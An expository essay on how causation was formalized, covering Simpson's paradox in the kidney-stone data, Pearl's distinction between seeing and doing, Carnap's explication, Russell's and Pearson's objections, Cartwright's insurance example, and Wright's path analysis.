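# How causation was formalized: causal graphical models as a precedent for the theory of agency

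## What it takes to make "cause" precise

A causal graphical model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, together with rules for working out what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers developed the theory mostly from the 1980s onwards, and epidemiologists and social scientists now use it to decide when data support a causal conclusion. For much of the twentieth century, many of their predecessors had thought causation too obscure for science. The theory formalized large parts of the concept, giving them exact definitions and rules that people can compute with and prove things about. Agency and incentives are still mostly informal ideas, and some of the people now trying to formalize them take causation as their precedent.

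### A reversal in the data

In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones. In one group, 350 patients had open surgery, in which the surgeon exposes the kidney. Another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole method that removes the stone through a small incision. The researchers counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases. The keyhole method succeeded in 83% and cost about half as much.

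That looks like an easy choice until one separates the patients by the size of their stones, as Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) does:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole method | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Surgery does 6 points better for small stones and 4 points better for large ones, but 5 points worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. It also appeared in early Covid-19 figures, where the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group.

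The arithmetic is correct. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates to its left, and the weights differ. Only 25% of the surgery patients had small stones, compared with 77% of the keyhole patients, and small stones are easier to treat by either method. Surgery's overall rate is therefore 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%, and the keyhole method's is 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%. The reversal could not have happened if the two groups had contained the same share of small stones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*, 2021).

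### The same numbers with a different story

A doctor who simply followed the percentages would choose open surgery after measuring the stone, whatever its size, but the keyhole method if the scan got lost, which can't be right. Most people who see the table trust the finer breakdown, which may well be correct for kidney stones but is not a safe rule in general.

The same counts could come from a study whose columns record blood pressure on the day after the operation, normal in the first and high in the second. Suppose the keyhole method, being gentler, tends to keep blood pressure normal, and normal blood pressure helps patients recover. Comparing the treatments separately at each level of blood pressure would then leave out one of the ways the keyhole method helps. The overall comparison, 83% against 78%, would be the one to use, as long as nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment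 and the result.

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces the standard trick of renaming a column to the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, who in 1981 compared a medical example and an agricultural one with the same data. In the medical example, the extra variable was the patients' sex. In the agricultural one, the "treatment" was a plant's colour and the extra variable was its height, which depended on the colour. It was sensible to use the separate tables for the patients and the combined table for the plants. Lindley and Novick concluded that investigators could not rule out the wrong table by any statistical criterion.

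We can still try to tell the two stories apart by looking more closely at the probabilities, and the usual tool is conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when, once Z is known, learning one gives no information about the other: P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z). For instance, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the association vanishes among people who drank the same amount the night before. Philosophers say that the drinking "screens off" the clothes from the headache. Extra knowledge can also create a dependence. Two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one came up tails can infer from a first toss of heads that the second was tails.

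Patterns like these carry some causal information, but not enough to determine what causes what. If Z causes both X and Y, then X and Y will normally be associated overall and independent given Z. The same is true if X causes Z and Z causes Y. The kidney data lack even this conditional independence, because treatment and success remain associated within each stone size.

The counts fit both stories. Of all 700 patients, 81 had small stones, had surgery and did well. If we start from the stones, 357/700 of the patients had small stones, 87/357 of those had surgery, and 81/87 of those did well. If we start from the treatment, 350/700 had surgery, 87/350 of those were in the first column, and 81/87 of those did well. Both products equal 81/700, and the same goes for every other cell of the table, because conditional probabilities always multiply out this way. The first order suits a world in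 which the column influences the treatment, and the second suits a world in which the treatment influences the column. Data from more patients would also fit both orders, so we could not use it to choose between them.

### Seeing and doing

Causal graphs show how the two stories differ. A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, with no loops. For the kidney stones, the natural graph has arrows from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success, and from treatment to success. Stone size is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In the blood-pressure version, the first arrow is reversed, running from treatment to blood pressure. Blood pressure is therefore a mediator, a step on the route from cause to effect.

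*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) sets out several possible graphs for the kidney data and chooses the one with stone size as a confounder, because doctors considered size when deciding whom to send to surgery. Someone has to supply this fact about the doctors from outside the data.

Definitions that leave the arrows out tend to go wrong here. In *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, Charig (1995) quotes a definition from Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, who had reanalysed the kidney study. They say confounding occurs when exposure and outcome are both "strongly associated with a third variable". Stone size fits this definition, but so would blood pressure after the operation, which it would be a mistake to adjust for.

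The arrows matter because they bear on what happens when somebody acts. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009), the text of a 1996 lecture, gives a simple example. Seeing that the grass is wet raises the probability that it rained, but wetting the grass ourselves doesn't change that probability. Ordinary probability notation has a symbol for "given that we see" but none for "given that we do". The same problem caused a bug in early artificial intelligence programs. Given the rules that wet grass means rain and that breaking a certain bottle wets the grass, a program would infer that breaking the bottle means it rained.

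An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, this removes every arrow pointing into the variable and leaves the other arrows in place. Pearl writes do(X = x) for the intervention that sets X to x, to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

In the kidney data, observing that a patient had the keyhole operation raises the probability that the stone was small from 51%, the figure for all 700 patients, to 77%. Giving everybody the keyhole operation would leave that share at 51%, because the choice of operation doesn't affect the stone's size beforehand. The operation could not be expected to repeat its 83% success rate, which it achieved mostly on easy cases. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) accordingly predicts "disappointing results" from such a policy. In the blood-pressure version, giving everybody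 the keyhole operation would move the whole population towards the first column, so the 83% should hold up. For the stone-size case, Pearl's theory provides a formula that weights the success rate for each stone size by that size's share of all patients, and a test of when a graph permits using the formula.

Pearl also thinks the reversal feels impossible because people confuse seeing with doing. If an action raises the chance of success in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' relative sizes, it must raise the chance of success overall. This is a theorem about interventions, and Pearl argues that people's only mistake is applying it to observed rates. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, disagree. They point out that the reversal is just as surprising with red and blue marbles of two sizes in two bags, where no causation is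 involved. In their survey, only 12% of students realised that the proportions in the parts do not fix the ordering in the whole. The marble example probably does show that some of the surprise comes from arithmetic alone, but it doesn't help the doctor choose an action.

### How to judge a definition

Lindley and Novick considered putting this in causal terms but decided against it, Pearl reports, "because the concept, although widely used, does not seem to be well defined". The complaint was fair in 1981, when their notation could not even express the statement that a treatment does not change a patient's gender. Treatment and gender were correlated in their data, and a conditional probability does not show which way the influence runs.

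By 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had worked out what makes a definition of such a concept good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his answer. He called the procedure explication, which means replacing a somewhat vague concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. The replacement should be similar enough to the old concept to take over its intended uses, and it should be exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can state general laws with it and connect it to theories that already work. Among candidates that do well on those three criteria, the simplest is best. All four criteria are matters of degree, and Carnap did not think that any explication was the uniquely correct one.

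Temperature is a good example. People first called things warm, then learned to rank one thing as warmer than another, and eventually could say that something has a temperature of 25 degrees. The number is exact and simple. It is also fruitful, because physicists can use it to state a law relating the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume, which they couldn't do with "warm". It is not perfectly similar to the everyday concept. Thermometers mostly agree with touch, but a metal railing can feel colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and in such cases we trust the thermometer. Carnap accepted some loss of similarity. Whales used to count as fish, for example, and excluding them gave biologists a more useful concept.

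A precise definition can depart only so far from ordinary usage before it loses too much of the word's meaning. Defining "A causes B" as "A and B are correlated" would be exact, simple and even useful for prediction, but it would go too far. Correlation is symmetrical, so mud would cause rain just as much as rain causes mud, and the rooster's crow would cause the sunrise. The word "fish" lost very little when it stopped covering whales, but "cause" would lose most of its usefulness, including any help in deciding what to do, if it no longer distinguished rain causing mud from mud causing rain.

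The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept does not solve the philosophical problem but is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once the language is improved. That reply doesn't fit causation well, because whether surgery would help a patient is a real question even if the patient asks it imprecisely. A definition of "cause" with no bearing on that question would have changed the subject. Strawson's objection is better taken as a reason to require that the precise concept stay close to the ordinary one in the uses that matter.

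### Three questions in one word

A single word may also need more than one replacement. Carnap's main example was "confirms". Saying that evidence confirms a hypothesis can mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis probable, above some threshold, or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Each meaning is clear enough alone, but mixing principles that hold for one with principles that hold for the other leads to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

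"What is a cause?" combines at least three questions. One is what causation is, or what it means to claim that surgery brings about more successes than the keyhole method. In his lecture, Pearl defines cause in terms of intervention: Y is a cause of Z if we can change Z by manipulating Y. A person could accept that definition and still not know which operation is better.

Finding out requires inference from data. In the usual account of the kidney stones, size is the confounder and surgery is the better treatment judged on success rates alone, but this assumes that no other confounder matters. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, raises the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have affected both the choice of operation and how well it went. Bottou says there is no way to know whether the conclusion would reverse again if this had been recorded. The operations also took place over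 thirteen years, from 1972 to 1985, and anything that changed in the hospitals during that time could be another confounder.

Another question is which event caused a particular outcome. Suppose a patient with a small stone had surgery and recovered, and that the true success rates for such patients are 93% for surgery and 87% for the keyhole method. Then between 7% and 14% of those who recovered after surgery would not have recovered with the keyhole method. The exact figure depends on whether the two operations tend to fail in the same people, which nobody can observe directly because each patient has only one of them. Even the exact figure would not settle whether this patient recovered because of the choice of surgery.

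## Why Russell and Pearson wanted science to drop causation

In his November 1912 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, a British philosophical society, Bertrand Russell argued that philosophers should stop using the word "cause". The published version, *On the Notion of Cause* (Russell, 1913), says the law of causality is "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly believe it harmless. If he was right, nobody needed a better definition of causation, because the advanced sciences had already replaced the concept.

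### Three definitions and a penny

Russell began by looking up "cause" in Baldwin's *Dictionary*, where he found three definitions that he thought incompatible with one another. He discussed them in turn.

One dictionary entry defined causality as the necessary connection of events in time, and "necessary" as what is true and would be true under all circumstances. Russell objected that a plain statement of fact, such as "Charles I was beheaded", has no circumstances to vary, since it is equally true every day. Only a statement with a blank in it, such as "if x is a man, x is mortal", can hold in every case. Russell made the time of the cause the blank, and added that the law must include the length of time between cause and effect. The law then becomes that for any event there is a second event and an interval of time such that, whenever the first event occurs, the second follows after that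 interval.

Another entry defined a cause by what people think or perceive when one process takes place "in consequence of" another. Russell dismissed this definition because it describes thoughts when the question was about processes, and because "in consequence of" already means "caused by".

The remaining entry, which was much clearer, defined the effect as beginning immediately after the cause ends. But time has no neighbouring instants, because between any two there is a third, so a cause that touches its effect must last for a while. If the cause changes during that time, only its last part touches the effect, and then only the last part of that part, and so on without end. If the cause doesn't change, it is hard to see why the effect didn't begin earlier. Russell concluded that there must be a gap in time between cause and effect.

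However, if time passes between a cause and its effect, something can prevent the effect. Russell imagines putting a penny in a ticket machine, only for an earthquake to upset the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to count the absence of earthquakes, and of anything else that might interfere, as part of the cause. But the more we include, the less likely the same cause is to recur, and a law about what always follows a cause is no use if the cause happens only once.

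Russell accepted that there are reliable sequences. A heavy enough stone, thrown fast enough at thin enough glass, may always break it. He thought such rules were useful early in a science and that scientists then left them behind. "Unsupported bodies fall" was a step towards the law of gravitation, but physicists went on to ask how fast bodies fall, which depends on their shape, the density of the air, the latitude and the altitude.

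Russell also allowed a weaker sense of "cause", in which striking a match causes it to light even though damp matches don't light. In this sense any sufficiently frequent sequence is causal, and he accepted that this makes night the cause of day.

### Formulas that run both ways

Russell said that advanced sciences use functions in place of causes. His example was gravitation, where there is "merely a formula" that gives the positions of the bodies at any time from their positions at two other times.

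Suppose a ball is thrown straight up, there is no air resistance, and gravity is 10 metres per second per second. If the ball is 15 metres up after one second and 20 metres up after two, its height after t seconds must be 20t − 5t². The same formula gives its later height of 15 metres at three seconds and its earlier height of zero at zero seconds. Most people would say that the throw caused the later heights and not the other way round, but the calculation is the same in both directions. Russell concluded that if earlier states "determine" later ones, then later states "determine" earlier ones just as much.

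Russell thought that an effect such as a death seems to have many possible causes, while each cause seems to have only one effect, because we describe effects vaguely and causes precisely. If the cause is instead a dose of arsenic and the effect is the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects.

Russell was wrong about scientists' vocabulary, or at least his claim didn't stay true. Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's paper, quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who noted that nearly every issue of the *Physical Review* had an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, searched the online archive of the journal *Science* from October 1995 to June 2003 and found "cause" in 8,288 documents.

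The point about equations still holds despite these counts. Physicists say that force causes acceleration, never the reverse, but the equation force = mass × acceleration can be rearranged to give any of the three quantities from the other two. Pearl says physicists kept writing equations in the office and talking about cause and effect in the cafeteria.

### Pearson's tables

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, wanted to drop causation for a different reason. Russell's main example of a science was astronomy, which has exact formulas, while Pearson was interested in subjects such as heredity and psychology, where one measurement seldom predicts another exactly.

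In 1888 Francis Galton compared people's forearm lengths with their head sizes and found a single number for how well one predicts the other. With suitable scaling, this number, now called the correlation coefficient, is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than a guess, and it is the same whichever measurement is used to predict the other. Galton attributed the correlation to causes that the two body parts shared. Pearson treated causation as the limiting case of correlation, in which one quantity completely determines the other. Since real measurements never reach that limit, he thought scientists should measure the degree of correlation and leave causation alone.

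In 1911, Pearson added a chapter on "the insufficiency of causation" to the third edition of *The Grammar of Science* (first published in 1892). In it, as quoted by Pearl, he called cause and effect a "fetish amidst the inscrutable arcana of modern science". He proposed replacing causation with the contingency table, which counts how often each value of one thing occurs with each value of another. He held that any scientific description of how two things are related reduces to such a table.

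The kidney-stone figures, a table of this kind, are a counterexample because the same counts fit two causal explanations that call for different treatments.

Pearson himself ran into a related difficulty. In a passage that Pearl reproduces on a lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*, Pearson observes that a mixture of different groups can show a correlation that is absent from each group. For example, height and hair length could be unrelated among men and among women but related in a crowd of both. Pearson called such a correlation "spurious", as opposed to "organic". But tall people in that crowd do have shorter hair on average, and the coefficient measures this correctly. The correlation seems spurious only in that it suggests a causal connection that isn't there.

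Pearl says that Pearson "exterminated causation from statistics before it had a chance to take root". As evidence of the lasting effect, he notes that an encyclopedia of statistics gave twelve pages to correlation and two to causation, one of which explained that correlation does not imply causation. Glymour, in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, also blames Pearson and the statistician Ronald Fisher for a distrust of causation that still leads researchers to write "risk factor" when they mean a cause.

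Pearl's account of how Pearson's hostility to causation began needs correcting. He writes that Pearson's "initial reaction" to Galton's discovery was to feel "like a buccaneer of Drake's days". According to the historian Eileen Magnello's *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, Pearson's response to Galton's book in March 1889 was quite cautious, and the enthusiastic version dates from 1934. Pearl mentions that Pearson was writing 45 years later, but still treats the memory as a record of what he felt at the time. The correction undermines the story of a sudden conversion, but Pearson's hostility to causation is still clear from the 1911 chapter.

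Statisticians also did not follow the doctrine strictly in practice. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, considers what kind of data leave room for a discussion of causation. *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that Galton, Pearson and Fisher used correlations to draw causal conclusions, often in support of eugenics. Pearson may have discouraged the word "causation" more than he discouraged causal inference.

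Pearl doubts that Pearson alone could have kept causation out of statistics for so long. He puts more weight on the language of probability, which has no way to express "mud does not cause rain". This seems the better explanation, because even a statistician who disagreed with Pearson would have found it hard to write causal claims in the ordinary notation.

### An insurance policy that doesn't lengthen life

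The best-known reply to Russell, Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), starts with a marketing letter she received from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. The company told her that its customers lived longer, on average, than people insured by commercial companies, but admitted that it "simply wouldn't be true" to say that she would live longer if she bought a policy.

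People with TIAA life insurance policies are more likely to live long than people without them. If that were enough to make buying a policy a good strategy, everyone who wanted to live longer should buy one. But TIAA insures college teachers, who presumably live longer whoever insures them. Russell's weaker sense of "cause" doesn't rule out the policy as a cause, because it counts any frequent enough sequence, and people with TIAA policies do go on to live long lives.

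Cartwright takes it as an objective fact that some strategies work and others don't. French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. Both facts held regardless of what the builders believed or how much they wanted to be rid of malaria.

A follower of Pearson could sensibly suggest comparing teachers who have the policy with teachers who don't, but Cartwright points out that choosing the right comparison takes causal knowledge. Her example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discrimination because it rejected a larger share of women than of men. The difference largely disappeared when researchers looked at the 85 departments separately, because women tended to apply to departments with high rejection rates. Many readers would accept this as a defence, because applying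 to a crowded department can cause a rejection. They would not accept it if the difference had disappeared only after somebody sorted the applicants by their skill at roller skating, which could happen in principle, because as far as anyone knows that skill doesn't cause rejections.

Cartwright agrees with Russell that causal laws do not follow from laws of association, but she thinks we need causal laws anyway. Her precise rule for which factors to hold fixed was an early attempt to formalize causation.

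She also draws the stronger conclusion that causal laws are objective facts about the world, over and above the equations of physics. The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Price quotes, finds her case for keeping causal notions "compelling" but rejects this conclusion. He complains that it seems to require "some sort of causal fluid" that the equations leave out, and wonders how anyone could find out about it. The insurance letter is good evidence that people who make decisions need to distinguish causes from correlations, but it does not seem to settle the matter, because they could need the distinction whether or not it belongs to fundamental physics.

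### Does the symmetry of physics rule causes out?

*A Relic of a Bygone Age?* (Farr and Reutlinger, 2013) examines Russell's argument from the symmetry of physical laws and finds that philosophers have used "time-symmetric" in two senses.

In the more familiar sense, a theory is time-reversal invariant if, for every sequence of states it allows, it also allows the reversed sequence with the velocities reversed, like a film played backwards. For example, if a planet can orbit its star clockwise, it can also orbit anticlockwise. Farr and Reutlinger argue that this doesn't threaten causation, because the two sequences are different histories, and earlier states could cause later ones in both.

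Russell meant that the state of a system at one moment, together with the laws, fixes both its earlier and its later states. To distinguish this from reversibility, Farr and Reutlinger imagine a law by which some quantity grows by one unit per second. A film of this played backwards would show the quantity shrinking, which breaks the law. But if the quantity is 2 now, the law still fixes that it was 1 a second ago and will be 3 a second from now. They think this kind of symmetry does conflict with a causal reading, because each state depends on the other, whereas if A causes B, then B does not cause A.

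Even this version needs another premise, that we should believe in fundamental causes only if they appear in the fundamental laws. The philosopher Tim Maudlin believes that earlier states of the universe produce later ones, and the symmetry of the equations alone doesn't refute him. Farr and Reutlinger treat the premise as a background commitment of Russell's followers, without trying to prove it. They also leave open whether the fundamental laws run both ways, since some versions of quantum mechanics may be exceptions.

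*The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) questions whether the backwards film would contain causes at all, because reversed processes are unstable under intervention. A falling glass will still smash on the floor if someone nudges it, but if someone nudges one of the shards in the reversed film, the shards will probably no longer come together as a glass.

The argument applies only to the fundamental laws, and Farr and Reutlinger say explicitly that biologists can go on looking for causes. They describe a proposal by David Albert and Barry Loewer for how one-way causation could arise from two-way laws. Albert and Loewer assume that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), with a uniform probability over the microscopic details of that state. They try to derive the one-way character of large-scale events from these assumptions and the two-way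 laws.

Price prefers to locate the direction of causation in the people who use the concept, and he borrows Russell's comparison of causation to the monarchy to explain his view. Someone who stops believing in the divine right of kings can become a republican, who thinks political authority is real but created by people, rather than an anarchist. Price's "causal republicanism" likewise treats causation as a useful and perhaps indispensable category that comes from us, as creatures who have to decide what to do.

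Ross and Spurrett also think that scientists are right to look for causes, but doubt that all scientists are looking for the same thing. Each discipline has its own patterns of causal explanation, and on their reading Russell's best point was that no single notion of cause underlies them. They cite evidence that everyday causal thinking was never about invariable sequences. Rats learn to avoid a food after one bad experience, even if they felt sick more than an hour later. Children between three and five can work out how to prevent a process that they have only seen running normally.

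### What a formal theory would have to answer

Much of Russell's paper poses no problem for formalizing causation. A new theory can start from a different definition, even if Baldwin's are hopeless. There can also be a gap in time between a cause and its effect. The kidney study, for example, related an operation to the patient's condition three months later.

The example of the penny and the earthquake is a problem only for a theory in which causes guarantee their effects. A formal theory can instead use probabilities or include a term for all the factors it omits. Its users then have to state their assumptions about those factors, which can be difficult, as the possible role of experienced surgeons in the kidney data shows.

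The symmetry of equations is a harder problem. Anyone can rearrange an equation, so a theory that writes causal relations as equations has to explain what the direction adds. Pearl answers that "A causes B" and "B causes A" differ in what they imply would happen if somebody set A or B from outside. He concedes that the universe as a whole has no outside, so causation disappears from a model that includes everything. The direction can also depend on where we draw the model's boundary. In Pearl's example of a person watching an object in their hand, we can study the object and say that the hand's movement changes the path of the light, or study the brain and say that the light makes the hand move.

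Russell came close to this idea when he called a system "practically isolated" if nothing that actually happens in the rest of the universe makes a noticeable difference to it. He said that one event causing another was just the simplest example of such a system, and he considered it "a piece of good fortune" when one exists. A formal theory of causation constantly relies on that good fortune, so it needs a way to specify where a system ends and explain why changing one part of it should leave the other relationships unchanged.

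## Three earlier formalizations: path analysis, probability-raising and Granger causality

In 1920, nine years after Pearson's chapter against causation, the American geneticist Sewall Wright published a method for calculating how strongly one thing causes another. Philosophers later tried to define a cause by how it changes the probability of its effect, and the economist Clive Granger defined a cause by how it helps forecast its effect. All three approaches were exact enough to calculate with, but each had a flaw that a later theory had to fix.

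### Wright's guinea pigs

Wright looked after guinea pigs for the US Department of Agriculture. Their coats had white and coloured patches, in proportions that varied widely even in families descended from many generations of brother-sister matings. Pearl and Mackenzie explain in *The Book of Why* that this was puzzling because the genetics of the day implied that so much inbreeding should make a trait uniform. Wright wanted to know how much of the variation came from heredity. He could not test this by experiment, and the correlation between two relatives' coats combines the effects of everything that might make them alike.

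*Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes Wright's solution. Wright drew a diagram in which arrows run to each animal's coat pattern from its heredity, from the environment that littermates share before birth, and from a remainder that he took to be mostly irregularities in development. Each arrow has a number, called a path coefficient. To define it, we imagine holding all the other causes of the effect constant while the arrow's cause varies as much as before. The coefficient is the standard deviation that remains in the effect divided by its original standard deviation. Its square is the share of the variance that this cause accounts for, and if the causes are independent and the diagram leaves none out, the squares add up to 1.

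Wright's tracing rule connects these coefficients to correlations. To find the correlation between two variables, we trace every permitted route between them, multiply the coefficients along each route, and add up the products. A route may go backwards along arrows and then forwards, but never forwards and then backwards.

Suppose Z influences X with a coefficient of 0.6 and Y with a coefficient of 0.3, and X influences Y with a coefficient of 0.5. The direct route from X to Y contributes 0.5 to their correlation, and the route from X back to Z and then forward to Y contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The correlation between X and Y is therefore 0.68, although only 0.5 of it comes from X's influence on Y. The correlation between Z and X is just 0.6, the coefficient of the arrow between them. The route through Y adds nothing because two variables do not become correlated just by having an effect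 in common.

The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who had measured the correlations (0.68 between X and Y, and 0.6 for each of the other pairs) and who trusted the diagram could recover the coefficient from X to Y:

(0.68 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5

The answer depends on which way the arrows point. If X influenced Z instead, the same correlations would give the same three coefficients, but raising X by one unit would raise Y by 0.68 in total, because part of the effect would pass through Z. We can't tell from the correlations which diagram is right, just as we couldn't tell from the kidney-stone counts whether the column influenced the treatment.

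For the guinea pigs, Wright took the strength of the arrows between parents and offspring from Mendel's laws. Let h be the coefficient from an animal's heredity to its coat, and e the coefficient from the shared environment. With random mating, the tracing rule gives a correlation of h²/2 between a parent's coat and its offspring's. Littermates are connected through both parents, which also gives h²/2, and through their shared environment, which adds e². The difference between the two correlations is therefore e², the share of the variation in coat due to shared environment. Wright attributed the variation that heredity and shared environment didn't explain to development.

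In a randomly mating population, Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities in development, which leaves almost nothing for the shared environment. (These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between littermates.) In a highly inbred family, by Pearl and Mackenzie's figures, heredity accounted for only 3% and development for 92%. Heredity's share was smaller because the inbred animals had nearly the same genes, not because genes had less effect. The percentages therefore describe the variation in a particular population, not how a guinea pig's coat would change if somebody altered its genes.

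In "Correlation and Causation" (1921), Wright came closer to a question about intervention when he asked how much weight a guinea pig gains from one more day in the womb. Pups born a day later weighed 5.66 grams more on average, but pups in small litters stay in the womb longer and also grow faster, so litter size is a confounder. Nobody could measure the rate of growth in the womb, but it appeared in Wright's equations only as part of a product, so he could solve them without it. He found that the extra day added 3.34 grams. The other 2.32 grams came from having fewer siblings, so a breeder who delayed a birth by a day should not expect to gain them.

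### The dispute with Niles

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University, a follower of Pearson, attacked Wright's method in the journal *Genetics* in 1922. He argued that causation could differ from correlation only if causes necessitated their effects, and that nobody had proved such a necessity in nature. But Wright did not need necessity, because his causes were partial. He could call heredity a cause of coat pattern even though it accounted for less than half of the variation.

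Niles also worked through some examples and got mathematically impossible values for the coefficients. Dong attributes this to Niles's diagrams, which had lines without arrowheads, so he could not have applied the tracing rule correctly. Niles later blamed the draughtsman for the missing arrowheads, but Dong finds this unconvincing because Niles's calculations show the same misunderstanding.

His better objection was that causes have causes of their own, so a diagram that included all the important ones "would cover the whole universe". Wright replied in 1923 that in practice "we can satisfactorily isolate a portion of the universe". This is the good fortune that Russell had described, and Wright gave no argument for expecting it. Dong says that later theory supplies one. A diagram can leave out the earlier history of its variables as long as the outside factors that affect them are statistically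 independent of one another. In the birth-weight example, whatever else affects the length of gestation must be unrelated to whatever else affects growth. If well-fed mothers carried their pups for longer and also grew them faster, the figure of 3.34 grams would be wrong as well.

Wright also denied making "the preposterous claim" that his method could deduce causes from correlations. The method combined correlations with causal knowledge that the user already had or, where that knowledge was uncertain, let the user work out what a causal hypothesis implied. Niles answered that the mathematics was sound if one granted the assumptions, "but I do not grant them". Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, treat the exchange as a truce with no clear winner. But Niles had misread what Wright claimed the method could do, although he was right that Wright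 needed to explain better when a small diagram is good enough.

### How structural equations lost their causal meaning

Hardly anyone outside animal breeding used path analysis for the next forty years. Wright himself applied it to hog and corn prices, working through 510 correlations without a computer. According to James Crow's memoir of Wright for the National Academy of Sciences (2024), publication was delayed because people thought it improper for an animal husbandman to write about economics. It went ahead only after Henry Wallace persuaded his father, the secretary of agriculture, to intervene. Crow thinks scientists neglected the method partly because they couldn't apply it routinely, since the user has to have a hypothesis and draw it.

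Even Wallace, who liked the method, could not see how it differed from multiple regression, which fits an equation for predicting one variable from several others. His confusion is understandable, because the formula that gave 0.5 above is also the formula for a regression coefficient when all the variables are on a standard scale. Wright's diagram adds a reason for including Z in the calculation and shows that the answer would mean something different if Z were an effect of X. Wright wrote in *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931) that path coefficients differ from correlations because they have a direction.

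In the 1960s the sociologists Hubert Blalock and Otis Dudley Duncan brought path analysis into the social sciences, where it developed into structural equation modelling. A structural equation can look exactly like a regression equation:

Y = bX + U

The notation does not show whether the writer means a structural equation or a regression. In a structural equation, b is how much Y would change if somebody raised X by one unit, and U is everything else that influences Y. In a regression, b is the slope of the best-fitting line, and U is the difference between Y and the line's prediction. In the earlier example, if nobody had measured Z, the structural b would be 0.5 and the regression b would be 0.68.

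The people who introduced these models knew the difference. The economist Trygve Haavelmo argued in 1943 that an economist who writes such an equation has an experiment in mind. Blalock warned in 1964 that data could establish only covariation and order in time, and that the causal part of a conclusion had to come from theory. But in the 1970s the statistician Karl Jöreskog's LISREL program made it easy to fit a whole system of equations to data and measure how well they fitted. Pearl says in an interview that its users forgot what the equations meant and thought they were doing statistics. In 1987 the statistician Bengt Muthén, whom Pearl quotes, thought it would be healthy for researchers to "abandon thinking of and using terms such as cause and effect".

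Economists kept the equations but never adopted Wright's arrow diagrams. In 1947 he had a chance to explain the diagrams to the Cowles Commission, an influential group of econometricians, but according to Pearl and Mackenzie he failed to get the idea across.

Denis and Legerski think that dropping the causal language was an improvement. In their view, path analysis is a powerful kind of regression, and any causal conclusion comes from assumptions the researcher made beforehand. They are right that a good fit proves little. Columbia Public Health's guide for researchers, *Path Analysis*, also warns that a model can fit the data without its causal hypothesis being correct, and the two diagrams for X, Y and Z fit equally well. But the breeder's question has only one right answer, and without the causal reading there is no reason to prefer 3.34 grams to 5.66, since both correctly describe the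 data.

Wright's rules work only for straight-line relationships in which the effects of different causes add up. If a gene darkened the coat only in pups from cold cages, no single number on the arrow from heredity could describe its effect. Wright also defined his coefficients as shares of variation. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that in his simple diagrams this gives the same results as imagining an intervention, but he had no definition of an intervention to use when the two gave different results.

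### The barometer and the storm

Philosophers started from David Hume's definition of a cause as something that its effect always follows. This definition wrongly rules out smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because many smokers never get the disease. A natural fix is to define a cause as something that makes its effect more probable, so that C causes E if P(E | C) is greater than P(E | not C).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes two problems with defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. Probability-raising is symmetrical, so if smoking makes cancer more probable, then cancer makes it more probable that a person smoked. The definition also counts a falling barometer as a cause of storms.

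For example, suppose the air pressure drops on 20% of days. On those days the barometer falls 95% of the time and a storm follows 60% of the time. On other days each happens 5% of the time, and the two events are independent within each kind of day. A storm then follows on 50% of the days when the barometer falls and on 6% of the days when it doesn't.

Hans Reichenbach worked out the first full theory of this kind in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. He said that C causes E if C comes first, C raises the probability of E, and no other event at the same time as C or earlier screens C off from E. The barometer fails the last condition because, once we know that the pressure has dropped, the chance of a storm is 60% whatever the barometer reads.

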